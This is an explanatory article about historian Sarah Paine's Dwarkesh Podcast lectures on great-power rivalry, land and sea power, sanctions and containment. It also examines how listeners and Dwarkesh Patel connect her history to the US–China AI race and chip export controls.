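# Sarah Paine's Dwarkesh Podcast Lectures and the US–China AI Race

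## The episodes and the theory of strategy they teach

Sarah C. M. Paine is an American historian of Russia, China and Japan who spent her career at the US Naval War College teaching strategy to military officers. Since 2023 she has appeared repeatedly on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where Dwarkesh Patel interviews historians, economists and AI researchers. The show has a large following in the technology industry. Paine talks there about how great powers win and lose long rivalries. She seldom mentions artificial intelligence, but some listeners have taken her history as a guide to the AI competition between the United States and China.

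According to the Clements Center, a national security institute at the University of Texas, Paine has degrees from Harvard, Columbia and Middlebury and spent nine years doing research in Australia, China, Japan, Russia and Taiwan. That research led to *Imperial Rivals* (1996), on the Russo-Chinese frontier, and *The Japanese Empire* (2017), among other histories. She also edited five books on naval warfare with Bruce Elleman, including volumes on blockade and commerce raiding, and much of what she tells Patel's audience about China draws on this naval work. She held the Naval War College's William S. Sims chair, and her *Foreign Affairs* byline, as reproduced in Dalton (2025), now includes "Emerita".

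Patel released the first episode in October 2023, an interview of nearly two and a half hours: Patel's *WW2, Taiwan, Ukraine, & Maritime vs Continental Powers*. It also circulates under a later title, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why dictators keep making the same fatal mistake*. Six lectures before live audiences followed in 2025, each with questions from Patel afterwards:

- India and Pakistan: Paine's *The war for India*, on how Moscow, Beijing and Washington courted the two countries during the Cold War. It opened a trilogy.
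- Japan in the Second World War, the middle lecture of the trilogy.
- Mao: Patel's *How Mao conquered China*, on a commander who won a civil war and then brought on a catastrophic famine.
- Britain against Hitler, 5 September 2025: Paine's *How Hitler almost starved Britain* (2025).
- Russia and China, 31 October 2025: Paine's *How Russia sabotaged China's rise* (2025).
- The end of the Cold War: Paine's *Why Russia Lost the Cold War*, which Patel introduced as the final episode of the series.

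One more lecture is harder to date. Podcast Digest's *Why Putin and Xi can't escape geography*, a machine-written summary, describes Paine speaking without questions from Patel and gives no release date. It lists her as having spent 24 years at the college. She had counted 17 in February 2018, so the lecture probably dates from about 2025 or after. Patel also told his audience to expect a lecture on how to end wars, which is not among the six.

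### From geography to wealth

Paine had worked out the theory well before she met Patel. Her fullest spoken account is *The Strategic Significance of the South China Sea* (Paine, 2018), a step-by-step talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. She later published the theory for general readers in *By Land or by Sea* (Paine, 2025).

The theory starts with whether a state can defend itself mainly at sea. Only a few can, among them Britain, which is surrounded by water, and the United States, which has an ocean on each side. These maritime powers can seek security through trade, allies and shared rules. A continental power has neighbours across a land border whom a navy can't stop, so it seeks security through a large army and control of territory, often territory that once belonged to others.

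The choice between army and navy also affects a country's politics. An army big enough to hold a long border is expensive, and rulers also use it to stop provinces from seceding and to keep themselves in power. Paine compares China's People's Liberation Army to a praetorian guard for the Communist Party. Britain could spend its money on ships and sink an invader before he landed, while its merchants kept trading. Sailors are also poorly placed to mount a coup because they are at sea. In the Cold War lecture, Paine suggested that this difference was part of why Britain's and Russia's economies developed differently, though she said she could not prove it.

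The death tolls differ too. Paine counts 326,000 British, 295,000 American and 8.5 million Soviet military dead in the Second World War. She puts total Soviet deaths, including civilians, at 25.5 million.

In her account, continental empires that last follow two rules: fight on one front at a time, and allow no great power on your border. So they fight neighbours one by one, destabilise the rising ones, keep weak buffer states in between and annex land when they can. The Russia–China lecture mostly gives examples of the second rule. In 1945, the Red Army occupied Manchuria and took home 83 per cent of its electrical power equipment, though China was an ally that had been fighting Japan for years. The method worked for centuries, but the rules set no limit on expansion. They also leave an empire surrounded by failing states and with few lasting allies, because the neighbours eventually realise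 what is coming.

The Industrial Revolution made conquest less worthwhile. Before it, power came from land, which yielded goods to sell and peasants to conscript. Industry brought sustained economic growth, which compounds. Conquest kills people and destroys the assets the conqueror wanted, while trade under rules that both sides accept lets both keep growing. Paine told Patel in 2023 that taking territory is a throwback to a pre-industrial way of managing security. Cheaper shipping added to trade's advantage. Paine gives the example of Malcolm McLean, a trucking company owner who took the wheels off his trailers and loaded them onto ships. By her figures, this cut the cost of loading a vessel from $5.86 a ton to 16 cents.

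Even with these advantages, a maritime power cannot beat a continental one alone. The British learned this against Napoleon, and Paine reduces what they learned to a few rules. A maritime power should protect trade so that its economy grows during the war, cut the enemy off from the sea, and arm and pay the land power that the enemy threatens most. It should fight at the edges, in places easier to reach by ship than overland, and should not open the war by sending an army against the enemy's main force.

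Paine illustrates this with Britain's war against Hitler. Germany answered the British blockade by sinking merchant ships, and nearly succeeded. Convoys, codebreaking, radar and the output of American shipyards turned the campaign against Germany, which lost 41 submarines in May 1943. Even then, the Soviet army did most of the land fighting. By Paine's count, it was tying down 228 Axis divisions at the time of the Normandy landings, while 58 were in western Europe and Italy.

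This also illustrates what she means by grand strategy, which is using all relevant instruments of national power together to pursue national objectives. Her counterexample is Japan in the same war, which relied on its armed forces, assassinated civilian politicians and ignored a finance minister who said the country could not afford it.

Geography decides less than the lecture titles suggest, because it limits what a state can do in a war but does not force it to start one. Paine points out that the United States began as a continental power and spent the nineteenth century taking land from Native Americans and Mexico. When Patel asked her whether trade beats conquest for everybody, wherever they live, she agreed; she dwells on geography because people who buy navies tend to ignore it. A country can also turn away from a maritime strategy, and notes to an interview Paine gave Foreign Affairs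 record her worry that the United States has started to do so, though the strategy served it well.

### China on the map

To apply the theory to the present, Paine uses a checklist from Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer who taught at the Naval War College in the late nineteenth century. Mahan named six things a country needs in order to be a full maritime power. Her verdicts, from the Britain lecture, are these:

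| Mahan's prerequisite | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| A moat against invasion | No | No |
| A dense internal transport network | Improving | Poor |
| A reliable way out to sea in wartime | No | No, except through an empty Arctic |
| A dense coastal population | Yes | No |
| An economy driven by commerce | More so under Deng Xiaoping than under Xi Jinping | Never |
| Stable government institutions | No | No |

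Her test for the last item is whether power changes hands openly and on a regular schedule, usually through elections.

The third row contains most of the military argument. Paine counts 20 neighbours for China, 13 by land and seven by sea, and the seas between them (the Yellow Sea, the Sea of Japan and the South China Sea) are narrow. That hardly matters in peacetime, but she argues that in wartime narrow seas close to merchant ships and become very dangerous for surface fleets, because anyone on the shore can reach them. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, used drones and shore-based weapons to push the Russian fleet out of its main base in Crimea. China's neighbours could buy drones, submarines and artillery and attempt the same.

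China would have trouble blockading its neighbors in return. Vietnam, Cambodia and Brunei can reach the ocean only through the South China Sea, so a Chinese blockade might work against them. Taiwan, the Philippines, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand all have other coasts, and to blockade those, the Chinese navy would first have to get past the islands and then stay beyond them.

When Patel took her to be putting Russia and China in the position of the Axis before the Second World War, Paine corrected him. She was claiming only that both countries are more exposed to blockade than the countries they might try to blockade, not predicting who would win a war.

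### Three ideas for reading a rivalry

Much of the teaching in the lectures comes through a small vocabulary that Paine reuses from one case to the next.

A state's primary adversary is the rival that most stands in the way of what it wants, and allies hold together when they share one. Through most of the 1960s, both China and the Soviet Union saw the United States as their primary adversary. Then in 1969 they fought over an island in a border river, and Soviet officials asked Washington whether it would object to a nuclear strike on China. Washington said it would. In Paine's account, Mao concluded that the Soviet Union was now his primary adversary. Within a few years he was cooperating with President Nixon, and the Soviet Union was paying for nuclear-armed forces along a second enormous frontier.

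Paine uses "half-court tennis" to mean studying a contest only from one's own side. Her example is the popular American belief that Ronald Reagan won the Cold War by outspending the Soviet Union, which ignores events on the Soviet side and so credits Washington with things that Moscow did to itself. She acknowledges the evidence for this belief. After the Cold War, estimates of Soviet military spending rose to at least 40 or 50 per cent of national output, where the CIA had guessed up to 20. But she also points to other causes. Oil had supplied up to 55 per cent of the Soviet budget, and its price collapsed. By 1990 some 76 ethnic rebellions were under way inside the country. Mikhail Gorbachev, unlike his predecessors, declined to send tanks into Eastern Europe.

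Lastly, a cooperative adversary is a rival whose mistakes unintentionally do much to advance your goals. In the mid-1930s Stalin feared a war against Germany and Japan at once, so he offered arms to both sides of China's civil war if they would stop fighting each other and fight Japan. They accepted, expecting Soviet troops to follow, but none came. Japan responded to the new alliance by escalating massively in 1937 and driving deep into China, well away from the Soviet border. Paine thinks China was easy to manipulate because decades of civil war had left it without strong institutions.

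### What to do about a rival

Paine believes that the West is in the early stages of a second Cold War, with Russia and China, and she would conduct it much as American governments of both parties conducted the first, through containment. The West would stop its rivals from expanding, keep trading and growing with everyone else, and wait. She considers Russia and China too big for outsiders to fix, so she wants the West to manage them and put up a "blast shield" to reduce the damage that reaches its friends.

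Sanctions are part of this, though she does not expect them to be watertight. According to Podcast Digest, she calls them "economic chemotherapy", a treatment that slows the tumour without curing it. Their effect comes from compounding, so the policy takes generations to work. Off the cuff, she told Patel that losing two points of growth a year might stretch the time an economy takes to double from 25 years to 75. That is about right for a country that slips from 3 per cent growth to 1, whose doubling time rises from 23 years to 70. After 75 years, the faster economy is roughly nine times its original size and the slower one about twice. She compares the result to the gap between South and North Korea.

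Paine values allies more than any weapon. China has several times the American population and a larger industrial base, so she sees no sense in the United States facing it alone, and she is scathing about trade wars against friendly countries. She also thinks the United States should avoid becoming the primary adversary of Moscow and Beijing at the same time. She argues that Putin is focused on Ukraine and Xi on Taiwan, at opposite ends of Eurasia, and that a war among the great powers might "superglue" the two together. Such a war might also go nuclear, since the losing side would be tempted to use whatever it had left.

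The last part of Paine's theory is that the winner should leave the loser a way back. At the end of the Cold War, President George H. W. Bush and Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany avoided humiliating Gorbachev. Kohl's government paid him billions of Deutschmarks as he gave ground on German unification, some of it for apartments for returning Soviet soldiers, who might otherwise have plotted a coup. Paine thinks this restraint gave Eastern Europe 20 years to join Western institutions before Russia pushed back. She would also leave China a way back. China already has influence in international bodies, and she would rather it argued there for different rules than seized Taiwan and earned what she calls a "timeout" from the world's trading order.

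### The AI race

People who believe in an AI race think the United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI first, and that who gets there first matters greatly. They usually reason that advanced AI could speed up science, industry and weapons design, including the design of better AI, so a short lead might grow before the other side could close it. Much of Paine's lectures will sound familiar to a listener who already holds this view. The rivals are the same two countries, small differences in growth turn into large ones, and a group of allies can deny an opponent particular goods, much as export controls now limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. But Paine developed her theory from ships, armies and trade, so a listener who takes advice about AI from it is making an inference of their own.

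## How Patel and listeners connect the history to AI

Neither Patel nor Paine argues from her history to the AI race from start to finish. A listener who wants that argument has to assemble it from several question-and-answer sessions, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A great power that misses a technological turning point can lose its position for generations. (Patel, citing China under its last dynasty.)
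2. The present may be such a turning point. (Patel, reporting what many people in San Francisco believe.)
3. Economic and industrial weight decides long contests. (Patel. Paine agrees that it matters a lot, but not that it settles the result.)
4. A small cut to a rival's growth becomes a large gap if it lasts. (Patel and Paine.)
5. So the United States should stay ahead of China in AI and keep advanced chips from it. (A listener's inference.)

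### The technological frontier

The most direct exchange comes in the session after Paine's Russia–China lecture and lasts little more than a minute. Patel had been struck by her maps of the Qing empire, which ruled China until 1911. He said that China was technologically ahead of the West for most of history but fell behind in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, just as the Industrial Revolution was getting going. He took this to show how important it is to be at the technological frontier, "especially at historically crux ...", and added that many people in San Francisco think the present is one of those times. He didn't mention AI, but given the city and the year, he almost certainly meant it.

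Paine answered by talking about US policy. She said the country should keep investing in innovation "instead of canceling all the science research projects", and she named alliances as the other great strength it was throwing away. She endorsed staying at the front but named no rival to beat and no deadline, and Patel then moved on to whether Russia and China would fight each other. Paine returned to the point at the end of her Cold War lecture, telling Patel that the technology businesses whose people he interviews depend on intellectual capital from universities. She thought cutting university funding would help make the United States a cooperative adversary, doing its rivals' work for them.

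Qing China only partly supports step 1, because Paine's explanation of its decline includes several other causes. After Paine's India lecture, Patel asked why China hadn't industrialised first, a question he said interests Progress Studies, a Silicon Valley community concerned with the causes of growth. Paine thought Europe was the case that needed explaining. It had rivers and seas that encouraged trade, and many competing states, none of which could conquer the others for long. It also had insurance and banking, so one sunken ship didn't ruin every investor. Nineteenth-century China went through rebellions that killed tens of millions of people. It had also been the leading civilisation in its region for so long that it found it hard to learn from foreigners. If she is right, a technological lead depends largely on competition and good institutions, and a government can't get one simply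 by deciding to.

The Soviet Union is a better example for anyone applying Paine's history to AI, because it was a great power that fell behind in computing. Paine told Patel that the Soviets "totally missed the computer revolution" and could not put chips into their missiles as the Americans did, which she says hurt them in the arms race. But she mentioned this in passing, after a lecture arguing that the Soviet collapse had many causes.

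### Does output decide who wins?

Patel's longest disagreement with Paine came after her lecture on Britain and Hitler, in which she credited Britain's maritime strategy. He proposed that Germany also had an effective maritime strategy, which sank 400,000 to 500,000 tons of British shipping in October 1940, and that it failed only because American yards eventually built ships faster than submarines could sink them. On this view, industry mattered more than strategy in winning the Battle of the Atlantic.

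Paine agreed that what she calls productive bases are important. She then suggested a "game of takeaway," in which you remove one factor and ask whether the battle turns out the same. She thinks it would have turned out differently without codebreaking, without radar, or if the Americans had disliked alliances and coordinated badly with Britain. She said people who offer a single cause are usually right that it is important, but they ignore the other causes.

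Patel replied that removing radar might have made the war longer, but the Axis had about a quarter of the Allies' combined GDP, and reversing that ratio would have changed who won. Paine answered that the outcome depends on what each side is fighting for. Japan beat Russia in 1904–05 with an economy a fraction the size of Russia's, because Japan's aims were limited and Russia had enough trouble at home that it was willing to settle. She also wondered whether Germany could have knocked Britain out by building submarines instead of surface ships and not declaring war on the United States, though she admitted she hadn't done the maths.

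Patel and Paine did not resolve the disagreement. Patel seems to have the stronger argument for wars fought to the finish, where odds of four to one are very hard to overcome, and Paine for wars with more limited aims.

Patel then raised a problem for Americans who want to use step 3. He asked which country today is in the position the United States held in the Second World War, and pointed to China's manufacturing, its shipbuilding and its trade, which is larger than America's. If output decides the outcome, China may already have the advantage. A believer in the AI race could reply that advanced AI could do the work of engineers and, with robots, of factory workers, so a lead in AI might make up for a smaller industrial base. This reply is a listener's inference that nobody made in the session, and it only works if AI leads to more ships and munitions before existing factories decide the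 outcome.

Paine would not compare the two countries until Patel told her which war he had in mind and what winning it meant. When he suggested Taiwan, she said China might be able to take the island, but "that lovely chip foundry that everyone cares about" would probably be the first casualty. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that American companies design, so a war there would set back AI development in both the United States and China.

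### Economy first, diplomacy second

Patel made a related argument in the Cold War session for "economy first, diplomacy second". The Soviet Union's break with China was a huge diplomatic gain for Washington, because Moscow then had to keep a million soldiers on the Chinese frontier. But Patel put the cost at 2 per cent of Soviet GDP, and said one or two years of faster growth would have covered it.

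The arithmetic holds up, though it leaves out what Moscow lost by having China work with its enemy. One year of growth two points higher leaves an economy about 2 per cent larger from then on, which is enough to pay for the garrison every year. Paine immediately replied that she didn't trust Soviet statistics. She had lived in Moscow in 1988–89, and acquaintances there told her about hospitals outside the city with no running water. That is a reason to doubt his figures, but it doesn't refute the principle.

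Paine had answered the general argument earlier in the same session, when Patel suggested that American foreign policy had been a sideshow because liberal capitalism was going to out-produce communism anyway. She said that without protection for Western Europe and Japan there would have been nowhere "to play the liberal economic game". Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were among the economies that made capitalism look so good by the 1980s, and she thought American policy had helped keep them out of communist hands.

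Someone who expects AI to raise growth enormously could take Patel's slogan as a reason to put AI ahead of nearly everything else, including alliances. Paine's reply has some force here, because an American lead in AI depends partly on allies. The most advanced chips require factories in Taiwan, lithography machines from the Netherlands, memory from South Korea and materials from Japan.

### From sanctions to chips

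In the 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Paine said that Soviet growth had fallen behind Western growth from the 1960s and that the compounding effects were enormous. Patel cited the economist Tyler Cowen's example that the United States would have ended up poorer per person than Mexico if its growth had been one percentage point lower every year from the late nineteenth century. Paine replied "Bingo" and connected the point to sanctions, which she values for slowing a rival's growth even when its behaviour doesn't change.

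Take two economies of equal size, one growing at 3 per cent a year and the other held to 2. The ratio between them after *t* years is (1.03/1.02)^*t*:

| Years | Ratio of the faster economy to the slower |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 1.34 |
| 70 | 1.98 |

A difference of one percentage point in annual growth, sustained for a lifetime, leaves one side with twice the economy of the other, but it does very little in a decade. That slow effect fits Paine's timescale, since she expects a second Cold War to last for generations. It is a serious problem for a listener who expects the AI race to be over in a few years, because sanctions of this kind would barely have started to work by then.

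The argument works better when applied to something that grows faster than GDP. Suppose two countries start with equal computing power for AI, and one doubles its supply every year while export controls hold the other to a doubling every 18 months. After three years, the first has eight times its original supply and the second has four times. The two economies took about 70 years to reach the same twofold gap. The numbers are invented, but they show why somebody might think chip controls can do quickly what Paine says sanctions do slowly. They don't show whether more computing power turns into a lasting lead.

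Paine did say something close to this about goods in general. She told Patel in the session on Britain that if China attacked Taiwan, other countries might keep trading with it but refuse to sell "certain categories of war materiel", and that even a partial refusal would slow China's growth. Export controls work in much this way, but she was describing a punishment for an invasion, with readmission to the trading order if China behaved better. The United States imposed its broad controls on advanced chips in 2022, when Taiwan was at peace, so applying her point to them takes a further argument.

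Patel doubted that sanctions on this scale were possible. He said that China trades more with the world than the United States does, and he wasn't confident that a coalition would form around Washington instead of Beijing. Paine conceded, "Not today," because the United States was not treating its allies well. Sanctions on chips are more feasible than sanctions on trade as a whole, because only a handful of countries make the most advanced chipmaking tools, and most of those countries are American allies.

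No listener seems to have published an argument connecting Paine's account of sanctions to chips, so the connection should count as an inference. The closest comparison is in a separate Lawfare interview with Nick Mulder, a historian of sanctions, which discussed parallels between today's semiconductor controls and the "ABCD circle", the American, British, Chinese and Dutch economic pressure on Japan before Pearl Harbor. The precedent is uncomfortable for supporters of the controls because slow economic pressure works only if the other side endures it instead of attacking. Japan was running out of oil and chose to attack while it still could.

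### Where Patel pulls the other way

Patel doesn't consistently argue for racing China in these sessions. After the India lecture, Paine recalled that Americans had felt they were losing the Cold War for most of it. American problems were public, while few outsiders could see how poor the Soviet Union was. Patel asked whether this held a lesson for "what people call the 'Cold War with China'". He suggested that a close look at daily life there might show that a lot was broken and that China couldn't compete in the long run.

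Paine wouldn't predict a winner. She pointed out that China's large economy, divided among its population, gives a low standard of living, and said this is the number that matters to human beings. Living standards probably aren't what matters most in an AI race, because a big country can assemble plenty of the chips, electricity and skilled engineers needed to train a large model while its average household stays poor. Paine remembers Moscow shops that smelled of rotten meat, yet the Soviet Union kept up with the United States in nuclear weapons.

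This question is hard to reconcile with Patel's later suggestion that China now occupies America's wartime position. He may have changed his mind, but more likely he was testing ideas. He introduced his theory about the Atlantic by asking to "try out a different theory", and Paine teaches by argument and counter-argument, so his questions are not reliable evidence of settled beliefs.

He was also sceptical about arms racing. In the Cold War session he said the Soviet Union had spent 2 per cent of its GDP on nuclear weapons alone at the peak, and asked what the point of one more weapon was when both sides could already destroy the world many times over. Paine said the size of the arsenals made little more sense to her than to him. A listener could apply this to AI too. If extra capability adds little security beyond some level, being permanently ahead is worth much less than the AI-race view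 implies. But the nuclear comparison fails if each advance in AI makes the next one easier.

Patel told Paine in 2023 that Chinese developers were behind on language models because it was hard to stop the models from criticising the Communist Party. The fullest case for an AI race on his show came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in a June 2024 interview that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China did and protect its laboratories' secrets in the meantime. Aschenbrenner's argument didn't rest on Paine's theory of maritime and continental powers.

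### The audience and its response

Much of the connection to AI comes from the podcast's audience and advertising. Patel told Paine in 2023 that his audience was overwhelmingly from the technology world, and he recorded later lectures in front of a crowd in San Francisco. AI companies paid for many of the advertisements. Scale AI, which sponsored the India lecture, advertised that it worked with the US government "to fuel America's AI advantage", and promoted Defense Llama, a product that helps military personnel plan operations and study an adversary's vulnerabilities. Labelbox, which supplies training data for AI models, sponsored the lectures on Britain, on Russia and China, and on the Cold War. A listener who hears these advertisements between accounts of great-power rivalry may well connect the two on their own. The sponsorships are not evidence that Paine makes this connection or that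 Patel chose her because of it.

The lectures are popular. Patel joked at the end of the series that, going by views per minute, he hosts "a Sarah Paine podcast", and Paine said she was getting emails from all over. But few listeners have made the AI connection in print, and one commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, called the lectures unrelated to AI. It is not known how many others make the connection privately. Paine leaves them free to do so. She told the audience at the Britain lecture that she was offering concepts and some data, and that they would have to reach their own conclusions.

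## What Paine says about technology and AI

Paine comes closest to discussing AI at the end of her first interview, in October 2023. Patel asked what she especially wanted his technology audience to understand about history and strategy. She told them to read broadly and to ask about whatever they were building, "Do these technologies privilege dictatorships or democracies?" She added, "I do not know the answer." (Her answer to Patel begins at 2:19:45 of the Dwarkesh Podcast recording.)

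Paine's example was the architecture of the internet. She suspected, though she said she didn't know, that China was selling surveillance and firewall systems to governments in its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of loans and construction abroad.

She also gave technologists a selfish reason to care. Their industry can be so vibrant, she said, because it lives "within the castle walls of this maritime order", where people follow rules and armed forces guard the outside. Dictatorships or bad strategy at home could breach those walls. Paine argued only that the industry depends on the political order, while advocates of an AI race usually stress that the order will survive only if American companies stay ahead. Both could be true. As a practical step, she asked whether businesspeople in the audience could invest over 20 or 30 years in the failing states south of the United States, so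 that people there made T-shirts, and eventually phones, instead of emigrating.

Patel objected that it is very hard to predict whom a technology will help. Gutenberg didn't know he was helping the Protestant Reformation, he said, and the inventor of radio didn't know he was helping Hitler. He added that people had at first thought AI would help with collecting information, but the need to censor language models was now holding China back.

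At 2:23:23, Paine replied, "It is hard," and added that the bright people in Patel's audience might have some insight into it. She neither agreed nor disagreed with what Patel had said about Chinese models. The opinion of Chinese AI in this exchange is therefore Patel's, and it concerns the models of 2023. Chinese laboratories now make the strongest openly released models.

### Satellites, bombs and a chip foundry

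Most of what Paine says about technology in the India lecture concerns spying and weapons. She explains (from about 0:30) why Washington kept paying Pakistan for bases. Before satellites could photograph the Soviet Union, the United States needed airfields for its U-2 spy planes and listening posts near the border to track missiles. Pakistan was close enough, but India was too far south. Once the technology changed, Pakistan lost much of its value to Washington, until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 restored it.

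Pakistan was working towards a nuclear weapon, but that invasion led Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to argue that concern about proliferation could not dictate security policy. Paine plainly disagrees. "Really? I thought that was our security policy," she told her audience, adding that proliferation tends to be irreversible. The United States imposed and lifted sanctions on Pakistan as its need for the country changed, and in 1998 India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons.

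Someone worried about AI could take this as a warning against dropping safeguards to beat a rival, while a critic of export controls could take it as evidence that on-and-off restrictions don't stop a determined government. Paine drew neither conclusion, and a bomb is very different from a language model. But this is one of the few places where she gives an opinion on trading control of a dangerous technology for an advantage over a rival.

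Paine mentions chips in *How Mao conquered China*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode released on 30 January 2025. Patel suggested that Mao's disasters had given later Chinese reformers the bad example they needed. Paine thought that was possible, but she wanted to credit Taiwan too (1:34:55). By her figures, Taiwan had a fiftieth of the mainland's population around 1990 and about 40 per cent of its output, which works out at roughly 20 times as much per person. She then brought up the island's chip foundry, presumably TSMC. "No one can duplicate it," she said, and she challenged Patel to name something in China of which that was true.

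Paine used Taiwan's chip foundry to make a political argument, whereas most discussions of the AI race treat it as a strategic asset that China might seize or the United States might lose. She argued that the losers of China's civil war studied their own failure, redistributed land, grew rich and became a democracy, which makes Taiwan a "rebuke" to everything the Communist Party stands for.

### What the Soviet Union missed

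In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode on the end of the Cold War, Paine says that the Soviets missed the computer revolution. The remark comes in the section starting at 0:56:10, where she and Patel discuss how central planning goes wrong. Soviet planners measured many goods by weight, so the country boasted of its television production because its sets were very heavy. Some of them caught fire. Without market prices, nobody could see how much material this wasted. Paine, who noted that she is not an economist, said that the Soviets had apparently missed plastics as well, and that Moscow shoppers had to bring their own glass jars to buy sour cream.

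Paine next discussed computers and the chips that the Soviets couldn't put into their missiles. She didn't say how such chips helped American missiles, though presumably they improved guidance. She also didn't mention Western governments' limits on selling computers to the Soviet bloc. She attributed the Soviet Union's lag to its own economic system, so the example is a better argument for healthy markets and research at home than for cutting off a rival's access to technology.

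Her lecture earlier in the same episode includes a stronger case for technological superiority. A nuclear power deters attack by ensuring that enough of its weapons would survive to hit back. Under Carter and Reagan, American submarines began to stalk Soviet missile submarines in their home waters, and Soviet commanders feared that an American first strike could destroy the weapons they needed to retaliate. Soviet Marshal Akhromeyev told his American hosts in 1987 that this was destabilising. Paine said one could argue that Moscow had to end the Cold War because it had neither the technology nor the money to respond.

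But she offered this as one of many competing explanations. A lead big enough to decide a rivalry may also frighten the losing side into a war. Paine thinks the Cold War came close to nuclear war. At 1:37:30 in the India episode, she credits its peaceful outcome partly to luck, citing a Soviet submariner who refused to launch during the Cuban Missile Crisis. She also recalls Able Archer, a war game under Reagan that Moscow for a while thought was real.

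Paine mentions two attempts to withhold technology, and neither stopped the country it was aimed at. In her Dwarkesh Podcast lecture on Russia and China, she recounts that Nikita Khrushchev refused to give Mao the plans for an atomic bomb after they quarrelled over Taiwan and a submarine base, but China tested its own bomb in 1964. Later, the Reagan administration tried to block sales of Western equipment for Soviet gas pipelines. The Europeans wanted to sell, and the Soviets built much of the system anyway. Paine doesn't say whether the Americans or the Europeans were right.

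After Nixon and Mao began to cooperate, the United States supplied China with naval technology in exchange for listening posts on the Soviet border. Paine approves of that bargain because the Soviet Union was then the main adversary. She seems to think that whether to sell a country advanced technology depends on who the main enemy is at the time.

In the Cold War episode, Paine also gives some evidence on the question she had put to technologists in 2023. Stalin used several intelligence organisations to keep track of everyone and know more than anybody else. But video recorders reached Moscow in the late 1980s, and Paine bought one for a local family in exchange for weekly meals. Russians watching a film gasped at the fruit section of a Californian supermarket in the background. Communications technology helped the dictatorship in the first case and undermined it in the second, so her examples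 don't settle the question for AI.

Paine gives her warning about university funding at the end of the episode, where she also warns against alienating allies and dismantling institutions. As in her reply about the technological frontier, she names American policy as the danger and doesn't mention Chinese progress.

### A long contest without a war

In the 2023 interview (2:08:41), Paine called conquest "negative sum" and applied the idea to Taiwan. She argued that China would level the island and hurt itself if it tried to take it, while both would make money if China left Taiwan alone and traded. She is not a pacifist, though, and in the Mao episode (1:10:35) she said that a world war is the last thing anyone should want, but that Britain was stuck with one once Hitler insisted.

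Paine wants American agreements to benefit both sides so that the other side has a reason to join. Her main example is the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. It looked generous, she told Patel in the Cold War episode, but "We made a fortune off of it, as did Europe." She objects to what she sees as Washington's recent turn towards deals that leave the other side with nothing.

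Even enemies can make agreements that benefit both sides. In 1960 India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty, which divided a river system that both needed for irrigation. The dams would cost a billion dollars, and the United States offered to pay half if both countries signed. Paine says it is the only agreement she knows of that brought both countries massive benefits, and that the United States got no lasting gratitude for it.

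Great powers can also agree about a shared danger. When Pakistan sent forces into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, its prime minister asked Beijing and then Washington for help, and both told him to withdraw because neither wanted a nuclear war. A listener might infer that the United States and China could agree on limits to dangerous AI while competing over everything else, though Paine hasn't said so.

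Avoiding a war would also give Russia and China time to fall out. Paine has warned against making the United States the primary adversary of both at once, and in the India episode (1:49:57) she said the partnership between Xi and Putin was certain to end. Northern China is short of fresh water, and Siberia's Lake Baikal holds about a fifth of the world's surface supply.

At 1:48:36 in the same episode, Paine called it infeasible for outsiders to change Xi's mind, because the people around him share his beliefs. Gorbachev's generation changed course only after deciding for itself that it couldn't go on living as it had. She therefore thinks the West should protect itself, work with its allies and enjoy life while it waits. She recalled that during the first Cold War, Americans paid for nuclear weapons but also bought houses and went to Disneyland.

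Paine has not said whether she would change this advice if AI seemed likely to settle the contest within a few years.

### Questions she declines to answer

Paine opens her lectures by saying that her views aren't those of the US government or the Naval War College. She is also quick to say when a question falls outside what she knows:

- In 2023, at 2:03:25, Patel asked how well China's army would perform in a war. "I don't know," she said, and suggested that the Vietnamese and the Indians had more reason to worry about it.
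- At 1:12:08 in the Mao episode she doubted that anyone could say what the world would be like in ten years.
- At 1:52:26 in the India episode she called her explanation of Europe's early industrialisation guesses, and recommended books on the subject that she hadn't read.
- In the Cold War episode she put her expertise on oil at "zero", and said that how to reform a brutal regime without losing power was far above her pay grade.

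Paine hedged little in her prediction about Xi and Putin, but she wrote her doctoral dissertation on the Russo-Chinese border. She seems more cautious about subjects outside her training, which would explain why she says so little about AI.

In the India, Mao and Cold War episodes, AI comes up only in sponsor messages. Paine doesn't claim in those episodes, or in the closing exchange of 2023, that the United States must win an AI race. She also makes no forecast about AI there and takes no position on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop advanced AI systems, whoever built them. Her silence isn't evidence that she accepts or rejects the idea of an AI race.

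Paine's main project outside the podcast is a history of the Cold War. She told Patel that it will explain each side's strategies through concepts such as the primary adversary and cover 1917 to about 1991. That period ended about two decades before the current AI boom began.

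## Objections to drawing AI-race conclusions from history

Hardly anybody has published an AI-race reading of Paine's lectures, and nobody seems to have published a critique of one. Most of the relevant objections come from people who dispute the AI race without mentioning her, or who dispute her theory of land and sea powers without discussing AI. These objections weaken the kind of argument a listener might build from the lectures, but few are attacks on Paine.

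### When a precedent applies

A historical analogy is an argument that a present case will go as a past one did because the two are alike in the ways that matter. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a simple discipline for such arguments in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before leaning on a precedent, you separate what you know about the present case from what is unclear and what you are presuming. Then you write down how the two cases are alike and how they differ. For the Cold War and AI, the list might begin like this:

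| Feature | Cold War | US–China AI rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Two nuclear-armed great powers | Two nuclear-armed great powers |
| Length | About four decades | A few years, as many AI-race believers expect |
| The challenger's economy | Central planning | Competing companies under a one-party state |
| Trade between the rivals | Very little | Heavy, including in technology |
| The technology | Weapons that people fire | Systems that can act by themselves |

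The length of such a list proves little, because an analogy only has to match in the features that produced the outcome. Paine gives several reasons the Soviet Union lost, and two of the important ones are slow growth compounding over decades and poor economic planning. The US–China AI race differs from the Cold War on both. The Cold War is therefore a better precedent for a patient strategy than for a rushed one.

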